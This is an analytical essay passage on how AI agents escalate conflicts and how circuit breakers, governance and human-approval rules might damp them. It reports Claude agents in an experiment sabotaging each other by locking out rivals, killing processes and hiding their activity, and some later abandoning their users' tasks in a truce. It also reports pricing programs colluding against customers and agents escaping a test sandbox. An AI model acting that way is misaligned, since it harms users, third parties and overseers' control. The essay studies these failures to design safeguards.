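The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those coming in. This gap is especially relevant to retaliation, because a similar check on an AI agent would compare the damage the agent does with the damage it receives, and so measure its reply ratio from outside. The check would detect repeated replies to the same attack even if the agent did not. It should run in separate software and before each act takes effect. Knight's main risk monitor covered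 trades only after they had happened, and an AI agent's operator may find out just as late that the agent has destroyed a rival's data.

### Rushing to beat the halt

A brake can also cause the behaviour it is meant to stop, if people rush to trade before it closes the market. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the limit seems to pull prices towards it.

China provided the clearest example in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent. After trading resumed, the index hit the 7 percent limit within seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), which quotes a broker who saw investors rush "to the door". On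 7 January the index hit that limit one minute after trading resumed, as DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports, and the market closed about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reports that the regulator admitted the breaker had amplified volatility.

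Defenders of circuit breakers blame the spacing of China's limits. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to trap investors until the next day. World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism* contrasts this with the American limits, which close the market for the day only if it falls another 13 points after the first halt. *New circuit-breaker rules have been tested already*, by the financial consultancy Kapronasia, explains why closely spaced limits are dangerous. During the first halt, each investor expects others to sell at the reopening and push the index to the second limit, so each has a reason to sell first.

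The American experience mostly supports this reply. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee used the Chinese evidence to recommend raising the first American limit from 7 to 10 percent. But on 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent and turned back without reaching 7. On three of the four days with halts, its lowest point was between 8 and 10 percent down, and on the fourth it fell 12.18 percent, short of the second limit at 13. A study by the exchanges found no magnet effect at either limit but had no evidence about the third, at 20 percent. The SEC kept all three. Neither episode isolates the effect of spacing, because there were only four American days with halts, and China's breaker lasted only four trading days, when investors were already nervous.

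Two feuding agents could have a similar reason to rush. Suppose a venue freezes their dispute once total damage reaches 200 units, and it is now at 180. The next agent to strike can trigger the freeze by doing 20 more units of damage, leaving the other unable to retaliate. Giving each agent its own limit of 100 units would remove this reason to rush, because one agent's attacks would no longer count toward the other's limit.

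A halt can also favor one side. If two delivery companies' agents are fighting over loading docks, a halt helps whichever agent holds more slots at that moment, and that agent may provoke one on purpose. The venue can weaken this incentive by restoring the bookings that existed before the dispute. Financial exchanges also cancel trades that go through despite a halt, as they did with about 5,000 options trades made after the halts of March 2020. Neither remedy works for irreversible damage.

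### Calm at other people's expense

A venue that judges its agents by how little they fight may reward the wrong behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers whose prices were set by learning programs. Each program tried different prices, received every seller's price from the previous round, and gradually favoured the choices that had earned it the most. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, although nobody had instructed them to cooperate and they could not send each other messages.

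To find out why the prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut its rival. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices stayed low for several rounds before returning to roughly their earlier levels. The program that started the price war usually lost more from it than it had gained by undercutting.

In their relations with each other, the two sellers behave very well. They punish an attack, limit the punishment, and return to peace without outside help, much as supporters of forgiveness would want. But their customers pay higher prices as a result. A circuit breaker that stopped price wars would make matters worse, because it would protect those prices from the competition that might bring them down. A venue that earns a percentage of each sale may not object to the high prices.

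The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude in a very simple market, so the experiment doesn't show how often real sellers' agents collude. But it shows that a brake must also measure harm to outsiders. For example, two delivery agents could stop retaliating against each other over loading docks by dividing the slots between them and shutting out a third company. A monitor that counted only their attacks on each other would report this as a success.

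### Who would operate the brake

Stock exchanges have a regulator, common rules and an operator who can halt all trading. Agents that buy and sell for different companies often have none of these. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, sorts such deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Its main point is that each step away from a single owner moves the controls further out of the deploying company's reach. It doesn't prescribe a policy, but the tiers help identify who could halt an exchange between agents.

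Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. As at Knight, the main difficulty is connecting the limit to an automatic stop and knowing when to use it.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The marketplace or booking platform is the natural operator of a halt, but members have to agree beforehand what counts as damage, who can lift a halt, and how to appeal. Where agents use several platforms, the platforms need to coordinate their halts. Under the American price bands, the exchanges follow a joint plan that applies the same limits to a share wherever it trades during the day. This reduces the problem seen in 2010, when prices kept falling in other markets after one paused.

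In an open environment, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, so there may be nobody who can stop both sides. Each operator can still stop its own agent. This is enough to end a spiral, but the operator who does so has to absorb or block any attacks the other side would have made anyway.

A wider brake would have to be operated by companies that agents depend on, such as those that host them, supply their models or process their payments. The SEC similarly makes brokers that provide market access responsible for checking the orders that pass through them. A payment processor could refuse a burst of hostile purchases, and a hosting company could suspend an agent that was flooding a rival with requests. But such a company might see only one side of the exchange, and suspending an agent could interrupt much legitimate work. An attacker could also do serious harm by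 tricking the company into suspending someone else's agent.

Two businesses that deal with each other regularly could use their contract to name a third party that can suspend both agents' permissions when either side reports a dispute, and that restores them once both operators agree. The suspension should be automatic, because Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. People should be involved only in lifting the suspension.

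An anonymous attacker will not sign such a contract, so the victim can count only on restraints on its own agent. This is also the starting point for those who would let an agent defend itself but require a person to approve any counter-attack.

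## The case for forbidding automated counter-attack

Under the strictest proposal, an agent defends its own systems automatically but strikes back only after a person approves. This sets its automatic reply ratio, and so the loop gain, to zero.

### Where containment ends

When automated security software notices activity that looks like an attack, it usually raises an alarm, blocks the connection or suspends the account involved, and isolates any machine the intruder may have reached so that the damage cannot spread. It then restores lost files from backups, closes the weakness, keeps a record and alerts a person. All of this is containment, because it happens on systems the operator owns or has permission to change.

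The agent may also study its records to work out who was responsible, since this harms nobody. Containment becomes counter-attack when the agent enters, damages or disables someone else's machine.

A mistake does much less harm when an agent acts only on its operator's own systems than when it attacks someone else's. An operator that has blocked a customer by mistake can unblock the account and apologise. If its agent has wiped a stranger's server, the operator may be unable to undo the harm, and the stranger may have an agent that retaliates.

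The line does not rule out every kind of retaliation, though. Suppose a delivery company's agent responds to one suspicious booking by barring a rival from all the company's docks for a month. The agent has stayed inside its own network, but it has harmed the rival, whose agent can do the same in return. So the rule also has to limit containment, for example by requiring that a block cover only what the attacker was using and end when the threat does. The rule is even harder to apply on a shared computer, like the one where Claude agents mistook each other's work for attacks, unless somebody first decides which files and processes belong to which agent.

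### The law on striking back

American law already broadly forbids private companies from counter-attacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter another person's computer without authorisation or to damage it deliberately, and it has no exception for victims of an attack. A company that deployed an agent to do these things would probably face the same legal risk as one that told an employee to do them.

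The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, and on those of others who had agreed in writing, but not measures that would substantially harm anyone else's systems. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and revived it temporarily in November. Counter-attack remained illegal during the lapse because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids it separately.

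Some members of Congress have tried to loosen the ban. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and 2019. It would have let victims enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes after notifying the FBI, but Congress did not pass it. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president commission private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers.

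Japan went further in May 2025, when its parliament passed a law that lets the police and the armed forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. They normally need approval from an independent oversight body first, but in an emergency they can act and report afterwards. Apart from this emergency exception, the law is close to the proposal for AI agents.

International law lets a wronged state take proportionate countermeasures, short of force, against the state responsible. The UN's International Law Commission warned in its 2001 commentary on these rules that a state relying on its own assessment of who was responsible does so at its own risk. A good-faith mistake would presumably be no more of an excuse if an automated system made it than if an official did.

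### MonsterMind

The best-known plan for automated counter-attack was MonsterMind, a US government program that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), described to Wired magazine in August 2014. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the main passage. The software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country, as other programs had done for decades. Unlike those programs, MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

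Little else is public about MonsterMind. Zetter (2014), in *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, calls the details scant and describes retaliation as a possible use of the system. The account relies on Snowden's word, so it is better evidence of an insider's worries than of what the NSA built.

Snowden worried that attackers can disguise where they are. He imagined somebody in China making an attack appear to come from Russia (quoted in Weaver, 2014, *Snowden reveals secret NSA cyberwarfare program*). *NSA's 'MonsterMind' Could Automate Cyberwar* (2014) adds that a counter-attack might hit people who have no idea that a hacker controls their computers. Attribution therefore requires finding out who controls a machine, as well as tracing the attack to it. A counter-attack on a bystander's machine harms the bystander and does almost no harm to the attacker,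 so it doesn't deter the attacker.

Automatic retaliation also gives outsiders an easy way to start a fight. If two companies' agents each return 1.2 times the damage they receive, a third company that wants to weaken both needs to forge only one attack, because the two agents will then keep retaliating against each other with increasing damage.

### Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Automatic retaliation can go wrong in these ways but might still be worthwhile if it deters enough attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this trade-off mathematically.

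The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal that either indicates nothing unusual or points, more or less strongly, to one or more suspects. The signal can be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

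Baliga and colleagues scale the payoffs so that retaliation costs its target 1. The defender gets y from retaliating against the guilty party and y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one. If the signal leaves it believing that a suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliation is worth

βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) = y − (1 − β)

so it retaliates when β is above 1 − y. With y at 0.25, it has to be more than 75 percent sure.

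An attacker strikes if it gains more from the attack than it expects to lose from the added risk of retaliation. Only the added risk matters, because a suspect may suffer retaliation for an attack it didn't make.

In this model, when the defender becomes more willing to retaliate, every attacker attacks less, or at least no more. Reducing false alarms also always helps, because each remaining alarm is better evidence of an attack.

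When there are several possible attackers and one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that one more after every alarm and the others less. The others then have less reason to fear retaliation, so they attack more too. A defender that always blames its usual enemies makes this worse. Wolitzky told MIT News that if a defender always retaliated first against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

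Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each kind of error. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence disguised its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics as North Korean. That same year the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but it was a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch. In the first and last cases, people had time to learn the truth before anyone struck back at the wrong party.

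Better sensors do not always solve the problem. In one invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but every attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel uses four fifths of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses half. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough about attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli. Eventually Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

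Another result counts against damping rules. Giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender will sometimes use it when it would otherwise have used a stronger one. In the model, adding a weapon more destructive than any the defender already has always strengthens deterrence.

### Committing in advance

An automated rule is a kind of commitment. In the model, a defender that can commit to a retaliation rule before any attack suffers fewer attacks than one that decides case by case, but the best commitment is selective. In one example with a weak and a strong warning, the defender retaliates half the time after either warning if it cannot commit, but if it can, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong warning and never after the weak one. The greater chance of retaliation after a strong warning deters real attacks, so a weak warning is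 more likely to be a false alarm.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three scholars, uses this to advise the American government to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and hold back when it isn't. This advice is not an argument for a complete ban, because a developer could build an agent that follows it, counter-attacking automatically when the evidence of origin is strongest and otherwise only blocking.

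The best reply to this is probably that attackers would adapt. Baliga and colleagues also found that an attacker able to imitate others prefers to imitate those whose attacks are easiest to detect and identify, because the evidence against them looks convincing. If attackers know which evidence triggers an automatic counter-attack, they have reason to forge it. A person might be fooled too, but can at least ask why a normally careful rival has left such obvious traces.

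The model also makes retaliation look safer than it is in real feuds. Its attackers never answer the defender's retaliation, so it has no loop gain and cannot produce a spiral. Baliga and colleagues note that if everyone could both attack and be a victim, mistaken retaliation might spread from one party to the next. It might also stop if a party hit by mistake can't tell who hit it.

### What false alarms cost

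A small example, based on another of their cases, shows how false alarms affect the value of automatic counter-attack. A rival has one chance a day to attack. An attack gains the rival $100 and costs the victim $200. The victim's agent detects 75 percent of attacks and counter-attacks after every alarm. Each counter-attack costs the rival $300. A justified counter-attack costs the victim nothing, but if the rival did nothing that day, the mistake costs the victim $1,000 in compensation and lost business.

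An attack is then worth $100 − 0.75 × $300, or −$125, to the rival. Holding back costs the rival $300 times the false-alarm rate. If this is less than $125, the rival holds back, which saves the victim $200 a day, but the victim still pays for counter-attacks it launches by mistake.

| False-alarm rate per day | Rival's average result if it attacks | Rival's average result if it holds back | Daily value of automatic counter-attack to the victim |
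|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$125 | −$3 | $190 |
| 10% | −$125 | −$30 | $100 |
| 20% | −$125 | −$60 | $0 |
| 40% | −$125 | −$120 | −$200 |

At 40 percent, the rule deters every attack, but the victim still loses $200 a day. Above about 42 percent, the rule no longer deters attacks, because a rival that will probably suffer a counter-attack anyway has little reason not to attack.

A 40 percent daily rate is plausible because an agent may examine thousands of events in a day. Suppose it checks 10,000 connections a day, 10 of which are attacks, and catches nine of them. With a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent per connection, it also accuses about 10 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of its counter-attacks hit somebody innocent. If the counter-attacks deter half of the attackers, the true alarms fall to four or five a day while the false ones stay at about 10, and more than two thirds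 of the counter-attacks hit the innocent. If the agent blocked connections instead of counter-attacking, the 10 false alarms a day would only be a nuisance.

### Speed and lost deterrence

The main objection to the ban is that people respond too slowly. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, report that hackers and rogue agents are moving faster than defences that rely on people alone, and that companies are increasingly automating how they detect threats and repair weaknesses. If an intruder can copy or destroy a company's data in minutes, an agent that has to reach a person before acting may be too late to protect the network.

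This argument is convincing for automatic containment, but it applies much less to counter-attack. Bomey and Sabin describe tools that monitor, quarantine, test and patch. When OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the platform used an AI model to assess the attack. Neither these tools nor that assessment requires an agent to damage anyone else's machine.

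A ban is hardest to defend when containment fails. An attacker may be overwhelming a company's connection from outside, or may already hold stolen files that it is about to publish. Disabling the attacker's machine might be the only quick remedy, provided the company has identified the machine correctly. Japan's emergency exception is meant for such cases. For AI agents, a similar exception could easily undo the ban, since the software under attack would probably classify almost any attack at machine speed as an emergency. Keeping someone on call to approve one of a few prepared responses would be safer, but a small company may not be able to afford it.

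The other objection is that a known ban removes deterrence. Schelling's argument for threats that nobody can call off applies here, because an attacker may expect a person to hesitate. But the ban covers only automatic retaliation, and a punishment that arrives the next day can still deter if it is likely enough. Suppose the victim of the earlier attack, which gains $60 by doing $100 of damage, does $100 of damage in return if it identifies the attacker and a person approves. If the chances of these are 80 and 70 percent, the expected punishment is $56, and the attacker gains $4 on average. If both are 80 percent, the expected punishment is $64, and the attacker loses $4 on average.

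Containment also deters attacks by making them less profitable. If good blocking and backups reduce the attacker's gain from $60 to $30, a 30 percent chance of full retaliation is enough for the attacker to only break even. An operator could probably get more deterrence from better defences than from a faster counter-attack, without hitting bystanders.

A company may also deter attackers by showing that it could retaliate. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, analysed a game in which the defender can signal its ability to retaliate but can't reliably identify attackers. In some equilibria, signalling deterred the attacker and left the defender better off.

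People who must approve a counter-attack may insist on too much proof, a drawback that supporters of human approval tend to overlook. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack containing the code is certainly North Korean, but one without it now seems less likely to be, so the United States retaliates for attacks without the code a third of the time instead of two thirds. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter. A reviewer who approves a counter-attack only when the evidence is conclusive could likewise encourage attacks.

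Defensive agents can themselves be manipulated, as the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) shows for popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is another reason not to let them attack outsiders on their own.

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes an early wargame that explored how automated forces might affect a crisis. The game predated today's language models, and people played all the sides. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and every side had autonomous weapons.

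The Chinese side, on the advice of its AI, sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand the move, so they missed whatever it was meant to signal. After the blockade failed, China sank an unmanned cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed submarine, and China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths made it "a different game after that".

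Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. They also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. An agent that misses such a signal does not lower its reply ratio. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, which is worrying because it makes accidents more likely when the other side is most nervous.

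The game also partly supports the case against a ban. The American and Japanese side left more decisions to people, which seems to have made it less likely to escalate, but it also spent much of the game reacting to China's moves. RAND called the work exploratory. One game with human players is weak evidence for how real systems would behave, so it is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for forecasting.

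### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have since taken a small step towards giving people time to intervene. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

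The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the US and China would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that the wider talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to keep the technology under human control.

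A channel of this kind could help with accidents and forged attacks, since one government could warn the other that an agent had escaped its control, or deny responsibility, before the other acted. But if both countries' defences fired back within a second, dozens of exchanges would take place before officials could make contact. The channel therefore works much better alongside a rule that a person must approve any counter-attack.

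A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An official who receives a warning at 3 a.m. also needs the authority to hold back the country's own systems, or a way to reach someone who has it.

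## Do the parties judge each other's hostility correctly?

To match an attack, an agent has to judge how much damage the attack did, how much its own reply will do, and whether the attack was intentional. Supporters and critics of damping rules disagree first about how well agents make these judgements. A rule that makes agents retaliate less corrects their error if they tend to overestimate the other side's hostility, but only gives the attacker an advantage if they judge it accurately.

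Suppose an agent perceives p units for every unit of damage it receives, and s units for every unit it inflicts. If it tries to match the damage it received, it will strike until the two seem equal, so the true ratio of damage inflicted to damage received is p/s. An agent that overestimates incoming blows by 38 percent has the same ratio, 1.38, as one that judges them correctly but perceives only about 72 percent of the damage it inflicts. The best-known experiment on people suggests they underestimate their own blows.

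### Matching a push

In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. Each person rested the left index finger in a moulded support, under a small lever. A motor began each trial by pressing on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. That person then pressed on the partner's finger for three seconds with the right index finger, and the two kept alternating. The researchers told each person to apply the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

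The force rose significantly in every pair, by an average of 38 percent a turn, and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. Compounding gives a similar figure: 0.25 × 1.38⁸ is about 3.3 newtons, or 13 times the original push. Both partners had a reply ratio of 1.38, so the loop gain was about 1.9. Either partner alone could have stopped the growth by returning less than 1/1.38, or about 0.72, of each push.

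To find the cause, Shergill and colleagues tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on the person's left index finger with between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the person then tried to reproduce the force on that finger. People consistently pressed too hard with their right index finger, but came much closer when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that people feel a force at about half strength when they produce it themselves.

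They propose that the brain predicts what each movement will feel like and weakens the expected sensation, which makes touches from outside stand out. The joystick breaks the usual link between moving one finger and feeling a push on another, so the prediction fails and the brain no longer weakens the sensation. On this account, two children who each insist the other hit harder are both honestly reporting what they felt.

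Later work has confirmed the effect in larger groups. Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, added 93 new participants to an earlier group of 28 and reanalysed three other sets of results. They found that the brain reduces the perceived strength of a self-produced force by a proportion rather than by a fixed amount. A proportional reduction would make a spiral speed up. At a constant ratio of 1.38 per turn, a force that had reached 3.3 newtons would rise to about 43 newtons over the next eight turns. If each person instead added a fixed 0.4 newtons to every reply, the force would rise by only 3.2 newtons every eight turns.

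### Harder pushes

A later experiment suggests that the exchange would have levelled off long before it reached 43 newtons. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, first had eight people feel pushes of 0.5 to 10 newtons from a robotic lever and reproduce each one with the same finger. People pushed too hard when the original push was below about 2 newtons and too gently when it was above. Two such people should therefore converge on about 2 newtons, whether they start higher or lower.

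Sixteen pairs of people, seated side by side with a curtain between them, behaved much as predicted. A robot started each exchange at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 newtons, and the pair passed the force back and forth six times. One pair, whose results Takagi and colleagues show in full, settled between 2 and 3 newtons.

Two people can return more force than they felt and still converge on a stable level. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person returns 1 newton plus half of what they felt. A push of 0.25 newtons then draws a reply of 1.13, a reply ratio of 4.5, while a push of 10 newtons draws a reply of 6, a ratio of 0.6. The first exchange goes 0.25, 1.13, 1.56, 1.78 and the second goes 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, and both converge on 2 newtons. In the linear model, b is 1 newton and g is one half for each person, so the loop gain is 0.25. Someone who measured the reply ratio only on small pushes would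 wrongly predict that the force would keep growing.

The 2003 pairs started at 0.25 newtons and stopped at about 3.5, so they may have covered only the rising part of such a curve. Takagi and colleagues also object to the follow-up with 12 people. Those participants pressed on their own fingers, so they felt the force in both the pressing finger and the one underneath. A person who presses on somebody else feels it only in the pressing finger. With only one finger to judge by, people return small forces too strongly and large ones too weakly. Takagi and colleagues take no position on whether the brain discounts self-produced force, but they argue that the discount cannot by itself explain what pairs of people do.

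So the 38 percent figure describes gentle pushes early in an exchange, and it is poor evidence that people who try to match will escalate without limit. But an exchange that converges doesn't necessarily end. Under the invented rule, two people keep pushing each other with 2 newtons indefinitely, and two agents with a similar habit would keep doing each other a steady amount of damage. Damping still helps, because if one person halved every reply, the pair would settle at about 0.9 newtons one way and 1.4 the other.

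Takagi and colleagues then repeated the exchange with 15 pairs of strangers who sat facing each other. In 11 pairs, both people returned much less force than they had received, and the force quickly died away. In the other four, both people behaved like the people behind the curtain.

The experiment could not show why. People may press more gently when somebody is looking at them, or strangers may have felt too close together without a curtain. They may also have seen or felt the partner's reaction and adjusted. It is also unclear whether they perceived the partner's push as weaker than it was, or perceived it correctly and pushed back with less force anyway. Takagi and colleagues think the pattern within pairs suggests that one partner's restraint makes the other hold back too. They propose to test this by having one person behind a curtain push back more weakly than they were pushed, and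 watching how the partner responds.

Part of that pattern may come from how Takagi and colleagues sorted people. They used the average force each person exchanged with a partner, so one partner's restraint lowers the average for both. Suppose one person returns half of every push and the other returns exactly what arrives. From a start of 8 newtons, they send 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so both have the same low average although only one of them under-returned. Either explanation gives damping some support. Restraint may spread to the other side, and even if it doesn't, one restrained partner can reduce the force of the whole exchange.

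### Slights and favours

The participants in these experiments were trying to be accurate, and a push on the finger is hardly insulting. People seem to be less even-handed when an act looks selfish. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* (2008), by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues, reports five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money.

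In the game Krakovsky describes in *How Conflicts Escalate*, some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it to the other player, while others started with nothing and took part of the other player's $100. A dictator who gives $50 and one who takes $50 leave the other player with the same amount. When the players swapped roles, people repaid giving equally but responded to taking more selfishly, even when the two had produced the same result. Taking tended to grow with further swaps.

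Everyone in this game saw the amounts correctly but interpreted them differently. Keysar told Krakovsky that people rated being given $50 as more generous than having $30 taken, even though the taking left them with $70. The takers did not realise how greedy they appeared, so each player could see their own last move as fair and the reply as an unprovoked escalation. Keysar advised that undoing a negative act takes more than repaying it in kind, which resembles the extra coin that a generous partner gave in the experiments on noise.

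The pattern varies between groups. *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that Singaporeans escalated in a taking game while Americans repaid in kind. In a giving game, Americans gave more and more while Singaporeans repaid in kind. A second experiment found similar results in Hong Kong. A third reproduced the pattern within a single culture by shifting people's attention between avoiding losses and pursuing gains. The Americans' even-handed response to taking is hard to reconcile with Keysar's results from Chicago, so over-repaying a slight is probably a common tendency rather than a fixed human ratio.

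People also misjudge why others escalate. The University of Chicago's *Why fight?* describes seven more experiments by a team that included Keysar, with over 1,000 people in public places in Chicago. Participants could give money to somebody or take it. Encouraging them to deliberate, even with very simple questions, made them less likely to escalate after a perceived slight. They were bad at predicting when other people would escalate, because they expected escalation to be a calculated attempt to deter future harm, when most of it seemed to be impulsive.

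This weakens the case for answering in full, at least between people, because a full reply is supposed to change the other side's calculations and an impulsive attacker hasn't made any. It also gives delay a use it doesn't have in the linear model, provided the agent spends the time reconsidering what happened.

### Three agents and one program

The closest evidence about AI agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, using several of its Claude models. Each run involved three copies of the same model, each with its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three were told to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. None knew at the start that the others existed. The program could not run in all three languages at once, so each agent's progress interfered with the work of the other two. Anthropic ran 120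 of these episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were "purposefully impeding their work". At first this was wrong, because each agent was only doing what its user had asked. Then the agents did begin to sabotage one another. They locked rivals out of their accounts, shut down rivals' programs and disguised their own activity, and the attacks became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

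The obstruction was real, but the agents at first mistook the motive behind it. Their belief in hostility soon became accurate, because once one agent had sabotaged another, the victim really was under attack. An investigator who arrived an hour later might have found three agents with fairly accurate views of one another's hostility, and nothing in their current behaviour to show that it had begun with a misunderstanding.

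Newer models made the same first assumption but were better at abandoning it. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that their rivals had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Some truces came only after an agent had locked the others out and then relented.

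A damping rule would probably have limited the sabotage, but it could not have ended the conflict. Even with a reply ratio of zero, each agent would have kept interfering with the others' work because its task required it. The agents needed to find out why their work kept disappearing and then have a person decide which version to keep.

Agents that settled the matter themselves did not always serve their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest, and the losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three users got nothing they had asked for. It adds that the researchers had deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and given the agents full control over the machines, which rarely happen together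 in normal use. The results therefore show how such a conflict develops but are little help in estimating how often one starts.

It is also unclear how much of the sabotage came from misreading. An agent that knew its rivals were innocent might still have locked them out to finish its own job. Anthropic reports no comparison in which the agents knew from the start why they were getting in one another's way. If the sabotage largely disappeared in that version, the main cause would be misreading rather than a willingness to harm others for the sake of the task.

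Another of Anthropic's experiments found the opposite error, misplaced trust. An agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy held at about 85 percent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Claude models therefore erred in both directions, suspecting innocent agents that obstructed them and, in some cases, continuing to trust a dishonest source that seemed to be helping. An instruction to assume good faith might reduce the unwarranted suspicion but make the misplaced trust worse.

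Any bias may also be more dangerous when both sides run on the same model. Anthropic found that copies of a model often act alike. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of shared code. When people retaliate, someone who returns more hostility than they received may well face someone who returns less, and the errors partly cancel. Two copies of one model will usually share the same error, so it compounds.

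There is less evidence about other companies' models. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where agents working for different users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. The groups did worse than a single agent serving everybody, and some agents made unsupported claims about other people. An agent that does this might also invent a motive for the people it deals with, though the claims in the study were not necessarily accusations. Some of the failed group orders succeeded on a simple rerun, but more did so when software refused an order from any agent with unread messages.

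### When undoing is not fighting

Researchers, like the agents, can mistake ordinary work for hostility. The clearest case concerns Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots, programs that make routine edits such as fixing links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied edits from 2001 to 2010 in 13 language editions. It counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, and treated them as a measure of disagreement.

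On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, compared with three times for people. Bots tended to revert each other in turn, sometimes for years, while conflicts between people were more often one-sided. The typical gap between successive reverts by two bots was about a month. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple bots built to be helpful can end up in long, pointless fights.

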